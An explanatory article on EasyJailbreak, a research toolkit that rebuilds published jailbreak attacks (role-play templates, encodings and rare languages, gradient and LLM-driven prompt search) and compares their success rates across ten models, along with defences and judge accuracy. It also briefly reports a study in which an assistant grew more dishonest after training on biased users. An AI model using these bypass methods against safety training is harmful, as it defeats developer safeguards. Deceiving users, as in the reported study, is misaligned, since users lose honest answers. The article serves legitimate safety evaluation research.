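# EasyJailbreak: Fudan NLP's modular framework for studying jailbreaks of large language models

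## What is EasyJailbreak, and who built it?

EasyJailbreak is an open-source Python toolkit for testing how well large language models resist jailbreaks. The natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai released it in March 2024 with researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gathers published attacks into one program, so a researcher can run them all against the same model with the same harmful requests and score the results the same way.

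Companies that release chat models usually train them to turn down certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The model under attack is the target model. Testers start from a list of harmful requests, or queries, all of which the target model should refuse. Many papers on jailbreaks use AdvBench, a set of 520 such queries from 2023. The attack disguises or rewrites each query in some way, and the tester then looks at what the model answers. The usual summary of the outcome is the attack success rate (ASR):

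$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{queries for which the judge counts the attack as successful}}{\text{all queries in the test}}$$

The judge determines whether a response counts as a success. It can be a person, a list of stock phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. If the judge counts 130 of the responses to AdvBench's 520 queries as successes, the ASR is 25%. The ASR depends as much on the queries, the target model and the judge as on the attack, so an attack with an ASR of 90% in one paper may well be weaker than an attack with 40% in another.

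Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built EasyJailbreak because jailbreak attacks were hard to compare. New attacks were appearing quickly, and their inventors often tested them on different data samples and target models. Many inventors had published no code, so anyone who wanted a fair comparison had to rebuild the attacks from written descriptions, which is slow and easy to get wrong. If a rebuilt attack performed badly, it was hard to tell whether the attack was weak or the copy was faulty. The Fudan team rebuilt the attacks once, using four kinds of interchangeable component, and published the result. They call each rebuilt attack a recipe. The paper gives the number of recipes as both 11 and 12. Its table of components lists 12, and the team ran 11 of them in its comparison of ten models.

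### Three families of attack

Zhou and colleagues sort the attacks into three families. Human-design attacks are prompts that people write by hand, such as ones that present the request as part of a role-play. Long-tail encoding puts the request into an unusual format or language that the model can read because of its broad pretraining, but that its safety training covered poorly. Prompt optimisation uses a program to search for wording that gets past the target model's safeguards.

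The comparison included three attacks from the first family, three from the second and five from the third. Hand-written prompts need hardly any computing time, though Zhou and colleagues warn that their success rate may drop sharply once developers update the model. Optimisation is the slowest method because the program has to try many versions of a prompt.

The boundaries between the families are loose. Zhou and colleagues class the JailBroken attack as human design, but at least half of the text changes they list for its recipe alter the spelling or encoding of the request, which seems much closer to the long-tail family. An average for "human design" therefore combines attacks that work in different ways, and it would be unwise to read much into a small gap between two families.

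### The release and the people behind it

Besides the paper, the team released a Python package, a screencast and the outputs of its experiments. The project's website, *An easy-to-use Python framework to generate adversarial jailbreak prompts*, has a public table of results whose averages differ somewhat from the paper's. Users can test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones such as GPT-4. They can also add their own models and queries.

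According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code repository dates from 31 January 2024 and has a GPL-3.0 licence. The licence lets anyone run, copy and change the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source code on the same terms. By August 2025, the repository had 699 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and 61 forks (copies made by other users). The code had last been changed in March 2025.

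The paper has 21 authors. Its core contributors include Weikang Zhou, Xiao Wang, Limao Xiong and Han Xia. Three senior Fudan researchers, Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang, are also co-authors. Gui writes in *Tao Gui* that he and Zhang lead a laboratory called NLP-LI within Huang's group. Gui is a corresponding author, along with Hang Yan and Jing Shao of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The paper ends with an ethics statement in which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit is dual-use, since it can serve attackers or defenders. They also endorse responsible disclosure, the practice of giving developers time to fix a weakness before the public learns of it. That endorsement is hard to reconcile with the release. The team made the package and the experimental outputs available to everyone, and the paper does not mention warning any developer in advance or observing a waiting period. The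 team also asks users to follow ethical guidelines strictly, but the GPL-3.0 license does not restrict how people use the software.

One reasonable defence is that the recipes reproduce attacks that other papers had already described, so the team had less to disclose than the inventors of a new attack would have. Still, a working collection is more convenient than separate papers, and Zhou and colleagues promote that convenience, saying the modular design makes new attacks easier to develop. They don't estimate how much of the benefit goes to defenders and how much to attackers.

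### An earlier toolkit from the same group

EasyJailbreak's design clearly descends from *TextFlint*, a toolkit that Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) had built three years earlier to test the older kind of language system that labels a review as positive or negative or picks out the names in a news story. Gui, Xiao Wang, Zhang and Huang co-wrote both papers.

TextFlint contains 80 text transformations, 20 for general use and 60 for particular tasks. The simplest introduce typing errors or replace a word with a synonym. A user supplies a dataset, a settings file and a model. The toolkit then alters the texts, estimates whether each new version still reads as acceptable language, and produces a report on where the model's accuracy falls. It also includes 16 ready-made adversarial attacks, which were already called recipes. When Gui and colleagues ran more than 67,000 evaluations on 95 models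 and systems, almost all of them performed markedly worse. The accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, fell by more than 50% on some tasks.

EasyJailbreak also has modular parts, recipes and an automatic report, but its scoring differs from TextFlint's. In TextFlint, each altered text has a correct label, so a program can count the model's mistakes by comparing its labels with the correct ones. A jailbroken model produces free text, so a person or program has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Any mistakes in that judgment affect the ASR, a source of error that TextFlint's main tests did not have.

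The group had also invented an attack of its own, CodeChameleon, a long-tail method from February 2024 that became one of EasyJailbreak's recipes.

### SafeAligner and the defensive side

Three months after EasyJailbreak, several of its authors published a defence called *SafeAligner* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. SafeAligner changes those probabilities as the target model writes, using two other models, a "sentinel" that the team tuned to respond safely and an "intruder" that they tuned to respond dangerously.

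To train the pair, the team collected 1,171 harmful queries from six public datasets. GPT-4 wrote safe responses to them, and a version of Llama 3 that the team had stripped of its safety training wrote harmful ones. After checking the responses by hand, the team kept 628 queries. They trained the sentinel on the safe responses and the intruder on the harmful ones.

At each step the method subtracts the intruder's probability for a token, $P_I$, from the sentinel's probability, $P_S$, and mixes the difference with the target model's own probability, $P_E$:

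$$P_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,P_E + \alpha\,(P_S - P_I)$$

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. In an invented example with α at 0.5, the target model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a token that would begin a refusal and 0.6 to one that would begin a harmful answer. The sentinel assigns them 0.8 and 0.1, and the intruder assigns them 0.1 and 0.8. The refusal token then scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the harmful one scores 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.05, so the refusal token now ranks higher. The softmax function then converts the scores back into probabilities without changing their order.

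Huang and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler option of letting the sentinel answer everything, because it had learned to refuse and its general ability had fallen by nearly half in some cases. Subtraction should avoid much of this damage. On a harmless question, the sentinel and the intruder should give most tokens similar scores, so the difference is close to zero and the target model's own scores determine the answer.

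Huang and colleagues adopted EasyJailbreak's three families of attacks and tested five attacks: two human-design, two long-tail and one optimisation attack, for which they also followed EasyJailbreak's procedure. They used 50 test cases per attack and had GPT-4 rate the safety of each response from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The table gives the average ratings over the five attacks and includes two simpler defences for comparison: Self-Reminder, which adds protective text around the user's input, and Self-Examination, which has the model check its own output.

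| Target model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Self-Examination | SafeAligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.83 | 2.14 | 3.21 | 4.24 |
| Phi-3-small | 3.15 | 4.08 | 4.02 | 4.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.37 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 4.92 |

SafeAligner helped most where the target model was weakest. On Llama-3-8B, which was already fairly safe, both simpler methods did slightly better. On Qwen1.5-7B, SafeAligner's results varied by attack in a way the averages don't show. It scored 4.92 against the two human-design attacks and the optimisation attack, but only 3.50 and 2.96 against the two long-tail attacks. The sentinel's training may have carried over poorly to unusual formats and languages, the same weakness that long-tail attacks exploit in the target model, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

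With this method, scores for the quality of ordinary answers dropped by less than 5% on Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-3-small and barely changed on Llama-3-8B. Raising α makes the model safer but its ordinary answers worse, and Huang and colleagues found a reasonable compromise between 0.4 and 0.6. A tighter restriction is that all three models must share a vocabulary, so in practice they took the sentinel and the intruder from the same model family as the target. The method also needs access to the target's token probabilities, so an outsider could not add it to a closed model that returns only text.

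Huang and colleagues chose not to use attack success rate (ASR), EasyJailbreak's main measure. They had seen models refuse at first and then produce harmful content later in the exchange, and they thought a single success rate was too crude for attacks that involve encodings and several languages. Their five-point score keeps more information than a yes or no, but it still relies on a language model as judge, and that judge can still make errors.

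### Safety work since 2025

Jailbreak testing does not seem to have become the group's main focus. Gui says he now works on reasoning, AI agents and alignment through reinforcement learning, and his selected projects include TextFlint but not EasyJailbreak. Some of the toolkit's authors have continued to publish on safety, though mostly on training methods.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) present one of these methods in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*. An attacker model writes prompts that expose a defender model's failings, and the defender learns from them. The researchers prove that under mild assumptions this process settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. EasyJailbreak's optimisation recipes also search for prompts that make a model fail, but they keep the target model fixed.

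*Governance in Motion* (Chenhao Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a constitution, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour. The researchers repeatedly revise it based on what the model does, train the model to comply, and then use the finished constitution to guide reinforcement learning. Without human labelling, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.741 to 0.935 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests. Five of EasyJailbreak's authors took part: Mingxu Chai, Shihan Dou, Gui, Zhang and Xuanjing Huang.

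Gui, Zhang and Xuanjing Huang also contributed to a study of models as judges, which bears more directly on how EasyJailbreak scores attacks. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) found that such judges can reach the correct verdict for incorrect reasons, and that checking verdicts alone doesn't reveal this. The study concerns judges that supply training signals, so it doesn't directly test jailbreak judges, but it gives a reason for caution about any judge validated only by its high agreement with human labels.

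The link between Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory has also lasted. Xuanjing Huang and Jing Shao co-wrote Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *VLSBench*, a safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, and Hu and colleagues (2026), *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. For the 2026 paper, the team simulated conversations between an assistant model and a mixture of ordinary and biased users, then trained the assistant on the results. The assistant became more dishonest even when only 10% of the users were biased, with no jailbreak involved.

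## How does it take an attack apart?

EasyJailbreak treats an attack as a search that repeats the same steps: choose a prompt, change it, discard it if it looks useless, and otherwise try it on the target model and score the answer. A run has three stages. The user prepares the inputs, the program repeats these steps until a stopping rule ends the search, and the user receives a report.

### From preparation to report

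In the preparation stage, the user supplies queries, seeds and models. A seed is a starting prompt template with a gap for the query. EasyJailbreak's documentation lists three sources of seeds: templates from earlier papers, a language model that writes new ones, and random generation.

Besides the target model, an attack can use an attacker model, which writes or rewrites prompts, and an evaluator model, which scores the target's answers. One model can fill two of these roles. In Zhou and colleagues' usage example, GPT-4 is both attacker and evaluator, and the target is Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model. In the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, GPT-4 is both target and evaluator, so it grades its own answers. That is a doubtful way to score them, because a model that doesn't recognise a request as harmful may not recognise its own answer as harmful either.

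The attack stage then runs as a loop:

1. The selector picks one or more prompts from the pool of candidates.
2. The mutator changes them.
3. The constraint discards changed prompts that are unlikely to be useful.
4. The target model answers the prompts that remain.
5. The evaluator scores the answers and passes the scores back to the selector for the next round.

The selector matters because the pool can grow quickly. If every prompt produced four variants and the program kept them all, one seed would have 1,024 descendants after five rounds. Recipes also need a stopping rule. The recipe for GPTFUZZER, an optimisation attack, has separate limits on queries, successes, refusals and rounds.

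The report contains the success rate and, for each query, the prompts, the target model's answers and the evaluations, so a researcher can reread the answers and check the scores.

### Selectors

EasyJailbreak has seven selectors. The random selector and the round-robin selector, which goes through the pool in order, choose prompts without using their past results. Two others rank the candidates. One keeps the prompts with the highest scores, and the other keeps those with the lowest loss on a reference answer, meaning the prompts after which a model assigns that answer the highest probability. The other three are explore-and-exploit rules, which, according to EasyJailbreak's *Selector Module*, balance prompts that have already worked against prompts the program has hardly tried.

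Suppose the pool holds three templates. Template A has succeeded 6 times in 10, B once in 10, and C has failed its only try. A greedy rule always picks the template with the highest success rate so far, which is A. It will not return to C as long as A's rate stays above zero. But one failure is very weak evidence, since even a template that works 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing its first try.

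One of the exploring rules is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each success rate. In the basic version, which *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) sets out, option $i$ gets the score

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is its success rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $t$ is the number of the current round. The three templates have had 21 tries between them, so this is round 22.

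| Template | Record | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 in 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| B | 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| C | 0 in 1 | 0.00 | 2.49 | 2.49 |

The rule picks C. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an option can score highest because its average is high or because it has had few trials. If C keeps failing, its bonus shrinks, and after three more failures the rule goes back to A. EasyJailbreak's version has an adjustable exploration coefficient, so it might switch back earlier or later.

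### Mutators, constraints and evaluators

Zhou and colleagues divide mutators into three types. Generative mutators have a language model rewrite the prompt, for example by rephrasing or shortening it. Rule-based mutators apply a fixed transformation, such as an encoding. Gradient-based mutators calculate how changes to individual tokens would affect the probability of a reference answer and change the prompt accordingly.

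The gradient calculation needs a model's internal parameters, so it cannot run on a closed model. In GCG, EasyJailbreak's gradient-based recipe, only the attacker model has to be open, so the search can use a different model from the target. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a transfer attack. In a direct attack, the prompts are constructed on the target itself. A low ASR for a transfer attack may only mean that prompts found on one model worked poorly on another.

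There are three constraints. In the first two, a language model checks whether a changed prompt is still harmful, since a mutator can water a request down until any model would answer it, or whether it is still on topic. The third sets a limit on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after reading the ones before it,

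$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for random strings of characters. Some deployed systems refuse inputs with high perplexity, so EasyJailbreak can apply the same test first, with a default limit of 500, to avoid wasted attempts.

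The documentation labels prompts under the perplexity limit "non-harmful", which is misleading because a fluent request for something dangerous would also pass. None of the 12 recipes uses this constraint. The final report also includes perplexity, but it is unclear which text is measured. Zhou and colleagues write that the report gives the perplexity of the responses, whereas the documentation describes an average over the attacker's final prompts.

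Evaluators can be rules, trained classifiers or generative models. The rules compare an answer with a reference text, the opening words of a reference text, or a list of phrases. The classifiers and generative models come in two versions, one that gives a yes-or-no verdict and one that gives a score from 0 to 9. A score is more useful for a search because it can distinguish an attack that nearly worked from one that the model refused outright.

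The evaluator's exact rule can make a large difference to which responses count as jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues describe the phrase-list evaluator as requiring a pattern to appear in the response. In the documentation, however, the patterns are signs of failure, and any response without one is a success. Under that rule, a garbled answer with no stock refusal counts as a jailbreak.

### How well do the recipes fit?

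The scheme has four components, but most of the recipes don't use all of them. The table follows the component list in Zhou and colleagues' paper. TAP was not in the paper's comparison of ten models. It is listed here as an optimisation attack because the documentation describes it as an extension of PAIR.

| Recipe | Family | Selector | Mutator | Constraint | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
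| ReNeLLM | Optimisation | Random | Yes | Harmfulness | Generative, verdict |
| TAP | Optimisation | Highest scores | Yes | Topic | Generative, score |
| GPTFUZZER | Optimisation | Five options | Yes | None | Classifier, verdict |
| GCG | Optimisation | Lowest loss | Yes | None | Rule, opening words |
| AutoDAN | Optimisation | None | Yes | None | Rule, phrase list |
| PAIR | Optimisation | None | Yes | None | Generative, score |
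| JailBroken | Human design | None | Yes | None | Generative, verdict |
| DeepInception | Human design | None | Yes | None | Generative, verdict |
| ICA | Human design | None | None | None | Rule, phrase list |
| Cipher | Long-tail | None | Yes | None | Generative, verdict |
| MultiLingual | Long-tail | None | Yes | None | Generative, verdict |
| CodeChameleon | Long-tail | None | Yes | None | Generative, score |

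Only ReNeLLM and TAP fill all four slots. Eight recipes have no selector, ten have no constraint, and ICA has only an evaluator. The selectors and constraints all belong to optimisation attacks. For attacks in the other two families, the scheme describes at most two steps, changing the text and evaluating the answer. These attacks work because of the wording of their template or the choice of encoding, which the scheme doesn't break down further.

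TAP fits the team's loop best and is probably the only recipe that uses all of it as drawn. EasyJailbreak's documentation gives TAP four phases (branching, pruning, querying and assessing, and pruning again), which correspond closely to the mutator, the constraint, the target with its evaluator, and the selector. ReNeLLM fits less well because its evaluator's scores don't determine which prompt it develops next. The README's version of the table lists no selector for it, and the random selector in the paper's version would choose without using those scores.

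An attack may still perform a step whose slot is empty. AutoDAN selects prompts with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new prompts mainly from the better-scoring ones, but the selection code is in the recipe rather than in a shared component. PAIR has no selector either, but its mutator uses a language model's scores to refine the prompts. MultiLingual translates the target's answers back into English, a step for which the scheme has no slot.

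This limits which parts a researcher can easily swap. It should be fairly easy to run GPTFUZZER with each of its five selectors and see how much the choice matters, but the same experiment on AutoDAN would mean rewriting the recipe. Zhou and colleagues ran whole recipes and didn't report any experiment that swapped a single component.

### The evaluator and the judge

Inside the attack loop, an evaluator's output can guide the next round, stop the attack early or simply record how it went. For the published comparison of ten models, Zhou and colleagues judged the results of every attack in a separate step afterwards, using one generative evaluator running on GPT-4 Turbo.

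Without a common judge, attack success rates would depend on how lenient each evaluator is as well as how strong each attack is. GCG's evaluator checks only whether an answer opens like the reference text. An answer that starts by agreeing and then gives only harmless generalities could pass that test, though GPTFUZZER's classifier might well reject it.

Chouldechova and colleagues mark this separation in their notation, using $J_0$ for the judge that an attack may use while it constructs its prompts and $J$ for the judge that determines success. An attack gains an advantage if the two are the same. Suppose it collects 20 answers to one query. If $J$ both chooses the best answer and grades it, the query counts as a success whenever any of the 20 would pass. If a separate scorer chooses, $J$ grades only that answer, so the ASR can't be higher and may be lower.

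Errors also add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, an attack that makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, found that many attacks inflate their success rates by exploiting such errors, so a fair comparison needs more than a common judge.

EasyJailbreak's comparison may have had this problem to some degree. Five recipes use the same type of evaluator inside the loop as the team used for the final judgment. If both evaluators used the same model and instructions, those recipes could stop as soon as they had an answer the final judge would accept. Zhou and colleagues don't say which model each recipe's evaluator used.

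A recipe with a different evaluator can instead score lower. If its evaluator wrongly marks an attempt as a success and the attack stops, the judge will record a failure, even though a few more rounds might have produced a real jailbreak. The final ASR therefore depends on both the attack and its evaluator.

Using a common judge also doesn't equalise the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. As a counterexample, they imagine a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Comparing one attack's success on a single attempt with another's best result from 50 is a similar mistake. Zhou and colleagues took each recipe's settings from its source paper, which keeps each recipe close to the original but leaves them with different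 budgets.

### A resemblance to TextAttack

Before EasyJailbreak, *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) had split attacks into the same number of parts, four, for attacks that mostly target text classifiers. A typical one replaces "perfect" with "spotless" in a film review, which flips the classifier's label from positive to negative although the meaning hasn't changed.

| TextAttack | What it does | Nearest part of EasyJailbreak |
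|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Decides whether the attack has succeeded and scores progress | Evaluator |
| Transformation | Generates changed versions of the text | Mutator |
| Constraints | Rule out invalid changes | Constraint |
| Search method | Queries the model and chooses which versions to pursue | Selector and the surrounding loop |

Like EasyJailbreak's evaluator, TextAttack's goal function judges whether an attack has succeeded and produces a score that the search method can use as a guide. TextAttack's constraints are also part of what counts as success. If a change turns a positive review into a negative one, the classifier is right to change its label, so the attack hasn't fooled it. EasyJailbreak's constraints mostly save effort, and a recipe can omit them.

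TextAttack's search method is also broader than EasyJailbreak's selector. It can hold a complete genetic algorithm, which AutoDAN has to keep in its own code. All 16 of TextAttack's ready-made attacks have a search method and at least one constraint, so they fill all four slots, while two of EasyJailbreak's 12 do. This four-part split suits word-substitution attacks well, and the 2021 survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* extended it into a taxonomy for them. It suits jailbreaks less well because many are fixed templates rather than searches.

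The two papers' introductions also share an identical sentence about the difficulty of comparing attacks "directly and fairly". Zhou and colleagues do not cite TextAttack, and the resemblance doesn't establish how they arrived at their design. They could also have drawn on their own group's TextFlint.

Morris and colleagues ran five of their rebuilt attacks and compared the success rates with those in the original papers, where figures existed. On film reviews, with BERT as the target, their version of TextFooler succeeded 88.7% of the time, close to the published 86.7%, but their version of BAE reached 61.5% against a published 48.3%. The same check would have been valuable for EasyJailbreak, but Zhou and colleagues' paper doesn't include one, so it doesn't show how faithful their copies are.

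## What did its comparison of ten models find, and how far do the numbers hold?

Zhou and colleagues ran 11 recipes against ten models from 2023, eight open-weight and two closed, and found an average attack success rate of 63%, though their abstract and conclusion give 60%. All the queries came from AdvBench, each recipe used the settings from its source paper, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the final responses. In the table below, the "All 11" column shows the paper's averages, and the family averages are calculated from its results for individual attacks.

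| Model | All 11 | Human design (3) | Long-tail (3) | Optimisation (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33% | 31% | 70% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 55% | 90% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 5% | 48% | 37% |
| Llama 2 13B | 37% | 1% | 52% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 60% | 67% | 93% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83% | 66% | 83% | 93% |
| ChatGLM3 | 77% | 61% | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| InternLM 7B | 71% | 53% | 90% | 71% |
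| Mistral 7B | 88% | 72% | 97% | 93% |
| All models | 63% | 47% | 77% | 64% |

The optimisation attacks took 764 hours on Llama 2 7B and 804 hours on Llama 2 13B, about a month of continuous running for each model. Zhou and colleagues write that a higher success rate on these two models compensated for the time. The optimisation attacks did succeed more often than the human-design attacks, which hardly ever worked on either model, but the long-tail attacks had a higher success rate than both.

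### Are closed models safer, and does size help?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that closed models are more secure. On average, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against their two closed models and 66% of the time against the open-weight ones (67% when recalculated from their table). But both closed models came from OpenAI, and the open-weight results varied widely. The two Llama 2 models averaged 34%, about the same as GPT-4, while the other six averaged 78%. This exception, which Zhou and colleagues also mention, suggests that the developer's safety training mattered at least as much as whether anyone could download the model.

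GCG also gave the closed models a small advantage, because the team could run it on them only as a transfer attack. It succeeded on 12% of queries to GPT-3.5 and none to GPT-4. Leaving GCG out narrows the gap between closed and open-weight models from 22 points to 19.

The team claims that a larger model isn't necessarily safer, based on two pairs of models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In both pairs, the average attack success rate was five or six points higher for the larger model. But the larger Llama 2 did better against five attacks, the same against two and worse against four. One of those four, ReNeLLM, rose from 31% to 69%. Most of the Vicuna gap comes from Cipher, which rose from 28% to 76%. Without Cipher, the gap is only two points.

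Two pairs are too few to show how size matters in general, especially when the larger model is only about twice as big, though they are enough to refute a rule that size always helps. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found the opposite pattern in newer models: three small ones deteriorated more under attack than five large ones. They call that finding tentative because they tested so few models.

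### What goes into the average?

The average attack success rates of GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B are two points apart, and which model looks safer depends on the mix of attacks. Over all 11 attacks, Llama 2 7B looks slightly safer. Without the three long-tail attacks, GPT-4 looks safer, averaging 19% against 25% for Llama 2 7B. Dropping only MultiLingual also reverses the order, with GPT-4 at 30% and Llama 2 7B at 34%. It is hard to say which mix would be right. The paper's average weights every attack equally, and the 11 attacks are ones the team had rebuilt, which may differ a lot from what attackers use.

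The ranking of attacks also depends on which models are included. CodeChameleon, the Fudan group's own attack, had the highest average at 80%, ahead of JailBroken and MultiLingual at 76% each. Without the two Llama 2 models, CodeChameleon averages 82%, while the other two average about 94% each.

MultiLingual's low success rate against Llama 2 may have nothing to do with safety. The attack translates requests into languages that are rare in the training data. It succeeded on 2% of queries with Llama 2 7B and none with Llama 2 13B, compared with 63% for GPT-4 and at least 94% for each of the other seven models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low rates to Llama 2's weak multilingual ability. If they are right, Llama 2 mostly failed to understand the requests, and a version with better language skills could have a much higher ASR with the same safety training.

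Maple and colleagues raise the same possibility for the low success rates of encoding attacks in their own tests. Sending Llama 2 harmless requests in the languages that MultiLingual uses would help show whether the model was unable to answer or refused to, but Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test.

### How accurate was the judge?

Zhou and colleagues compared five automated judges with human labels on 400 responses. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks that a judge labelled as jailbreaks, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it labelled as jailbreaks.

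| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.5% | 94.4% | 7.4% | 12 min |
| GPTFUZZER's classifier | 90.5% | 84.5% | 3.9% | 15 s |
| ChatGPT | 85.5% | 85.7% | 14.7% | 3 min |
| Llama Guard 7B | 79.75% | 64.3% | 5.4% | 3 min 30 s |
| Rule matching | 66.75% | 74.0% | 40.2% | 1 s |

GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate and the slowest. GPTFUZZER's classifier was nearly as accurate, took a fraction of the time and produced fewer false positives, but it missed more real jailbreaks.

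These error rates make it possible to estimate how far a measured ASR is from the true one. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge should report

$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta)$$

because it recognises most of the real jailbreaks and adds some of the failures by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

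$$\theta = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Correcting GPT-4's measured 33% for the judge's errors gives (0.33 − 0.0735) / (0.9438 − 0.0735), or about 29.5%. With rule matching as the judge, the same 29.5% would have been measured as 0.740 × 0.295 + 0.402 × 0.705, or about 50%. Switching to rule matching could therefore have added 17 points to GPT-4's reported ASR without any change in its answers.

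The corrected figure of 29.5% is quite uncertain. The percentages in the table fit a sample of 196 real jailbreaks and 204 failures, with GPT-4 Turbo wrongly counting 15 of the failures as jailbreaks. With so few errors, its false-positive rate could plausibly be between 4.5% and 12%, which would put the corrected figure between about 26% and 32%.

A more serious problem is that the correction assumes the same error rates for every model and attack, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. A judge that wrongly counts 7.4% of failed attempts as successes should produce an ASR of about 7% even for an attack that never works. Yet 7 of the 110 combinations of model and attack have an ASR of 0%. Flat refusals are probably easy to judge, so the errors would be concentrated in less clear-cut answers. I would treat the 29.5% as a rough indication of how much the judge matters.

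The ranking can also be wrong if the judge errs differently on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. A much smaller difference would matter for GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B. If the judge's false-positive rate were three points higher on GPT-4's answers, the two models would appear about two points apart even if they were equally safe.

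Later studies have found larger differences. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard's judgments matched people's on 77% of responses from DeepSeek-7B and 93% from Llama 3.1 8B. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy also depends on the attack, and that the same attack can be harder to judge on one model than on another. That audit covered only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so its very low accuracies, often close to chance, apply to difficult cases.

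### Two versions of the results

The results table on the EasyJailbreak website disagrees with the paper. The figures for ReNeLLM, JailBroken, DeepInception, MultiLingual and GCG match, and those for ICA are mostly close. The other four attacks that appear in both tables have some large discrepancies:

| Attack and target model | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher on ChatGLM3 | 78% | 32% |
| Cipher on Vicuna 7B | 28% | 57% |
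| GPTFUZZER on GPT-3.5 | 35% | 86% |
| AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B | 51% | 25% |
| PAIR on Llama 2 7B | 27% | 52% |

The last two rows look almost as if someone had swapped the columns, but the results for other models don't fit that explanation.

The website's table also has layout mistakes. It has two columns headed JailBroken and none for CodeChameleon. The rows for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B are one value short, so some of their figures appear under the wrong heading. The column averages show that the missing values are for AutoDAN.

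The row averages count JailBroken once, but the three incomplete rows average nine attacks and the others ten, which changes the ranking. On the website, the two Llama 2 models average 28% and 29%, both below GPT-4's 31%. With the paper's AutoDAN figures filled in, GPT-4 falls to 28% and Llama 2 13B rises to 33%.

Neither the paper, the website nor the project's README explains why the figures differ. The team may have rerun some attacks or changed a judge or a setting, but that is a guess. The README on Ecosyste.ms links to the raw results for all 11 recipes. A Stanford catalogue entry, AIMS's *Emoji Attack (released EasyJailbreak results)*, also lists 15,153 items from a redistributed set of attack inputs, model outputs and success labels. Researchers could use these files to look for the cause of the discrepancy and to run a newer judge on the old responses.

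### Which comparisons are fair?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must represent comparable quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and they must have measurement validity. EasyJailbreak's protocol helps with both by using the same queries and the same judge throughout, so differences in test set or judge can't explain the results.

The numbers are most reliable for comparing models under the same attack. JailBroken succeeded on 100% of queries with Vicuna 7B and 6% with Llama 2 7B. Uneven judging is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, though it could easily explain one of a few points.

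Comparisons between attacks are weaker because the recipes make different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. The first figure came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each query, and the second from a single response. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses would be 98%.

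Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each at a very random setting, and found at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. They note that many of these requests were not clearly harmful, so the figure would probably be lower on AdvBench. Still, an attack that makes many attempts should outperform plain repeated sampling before anyone credits its design.

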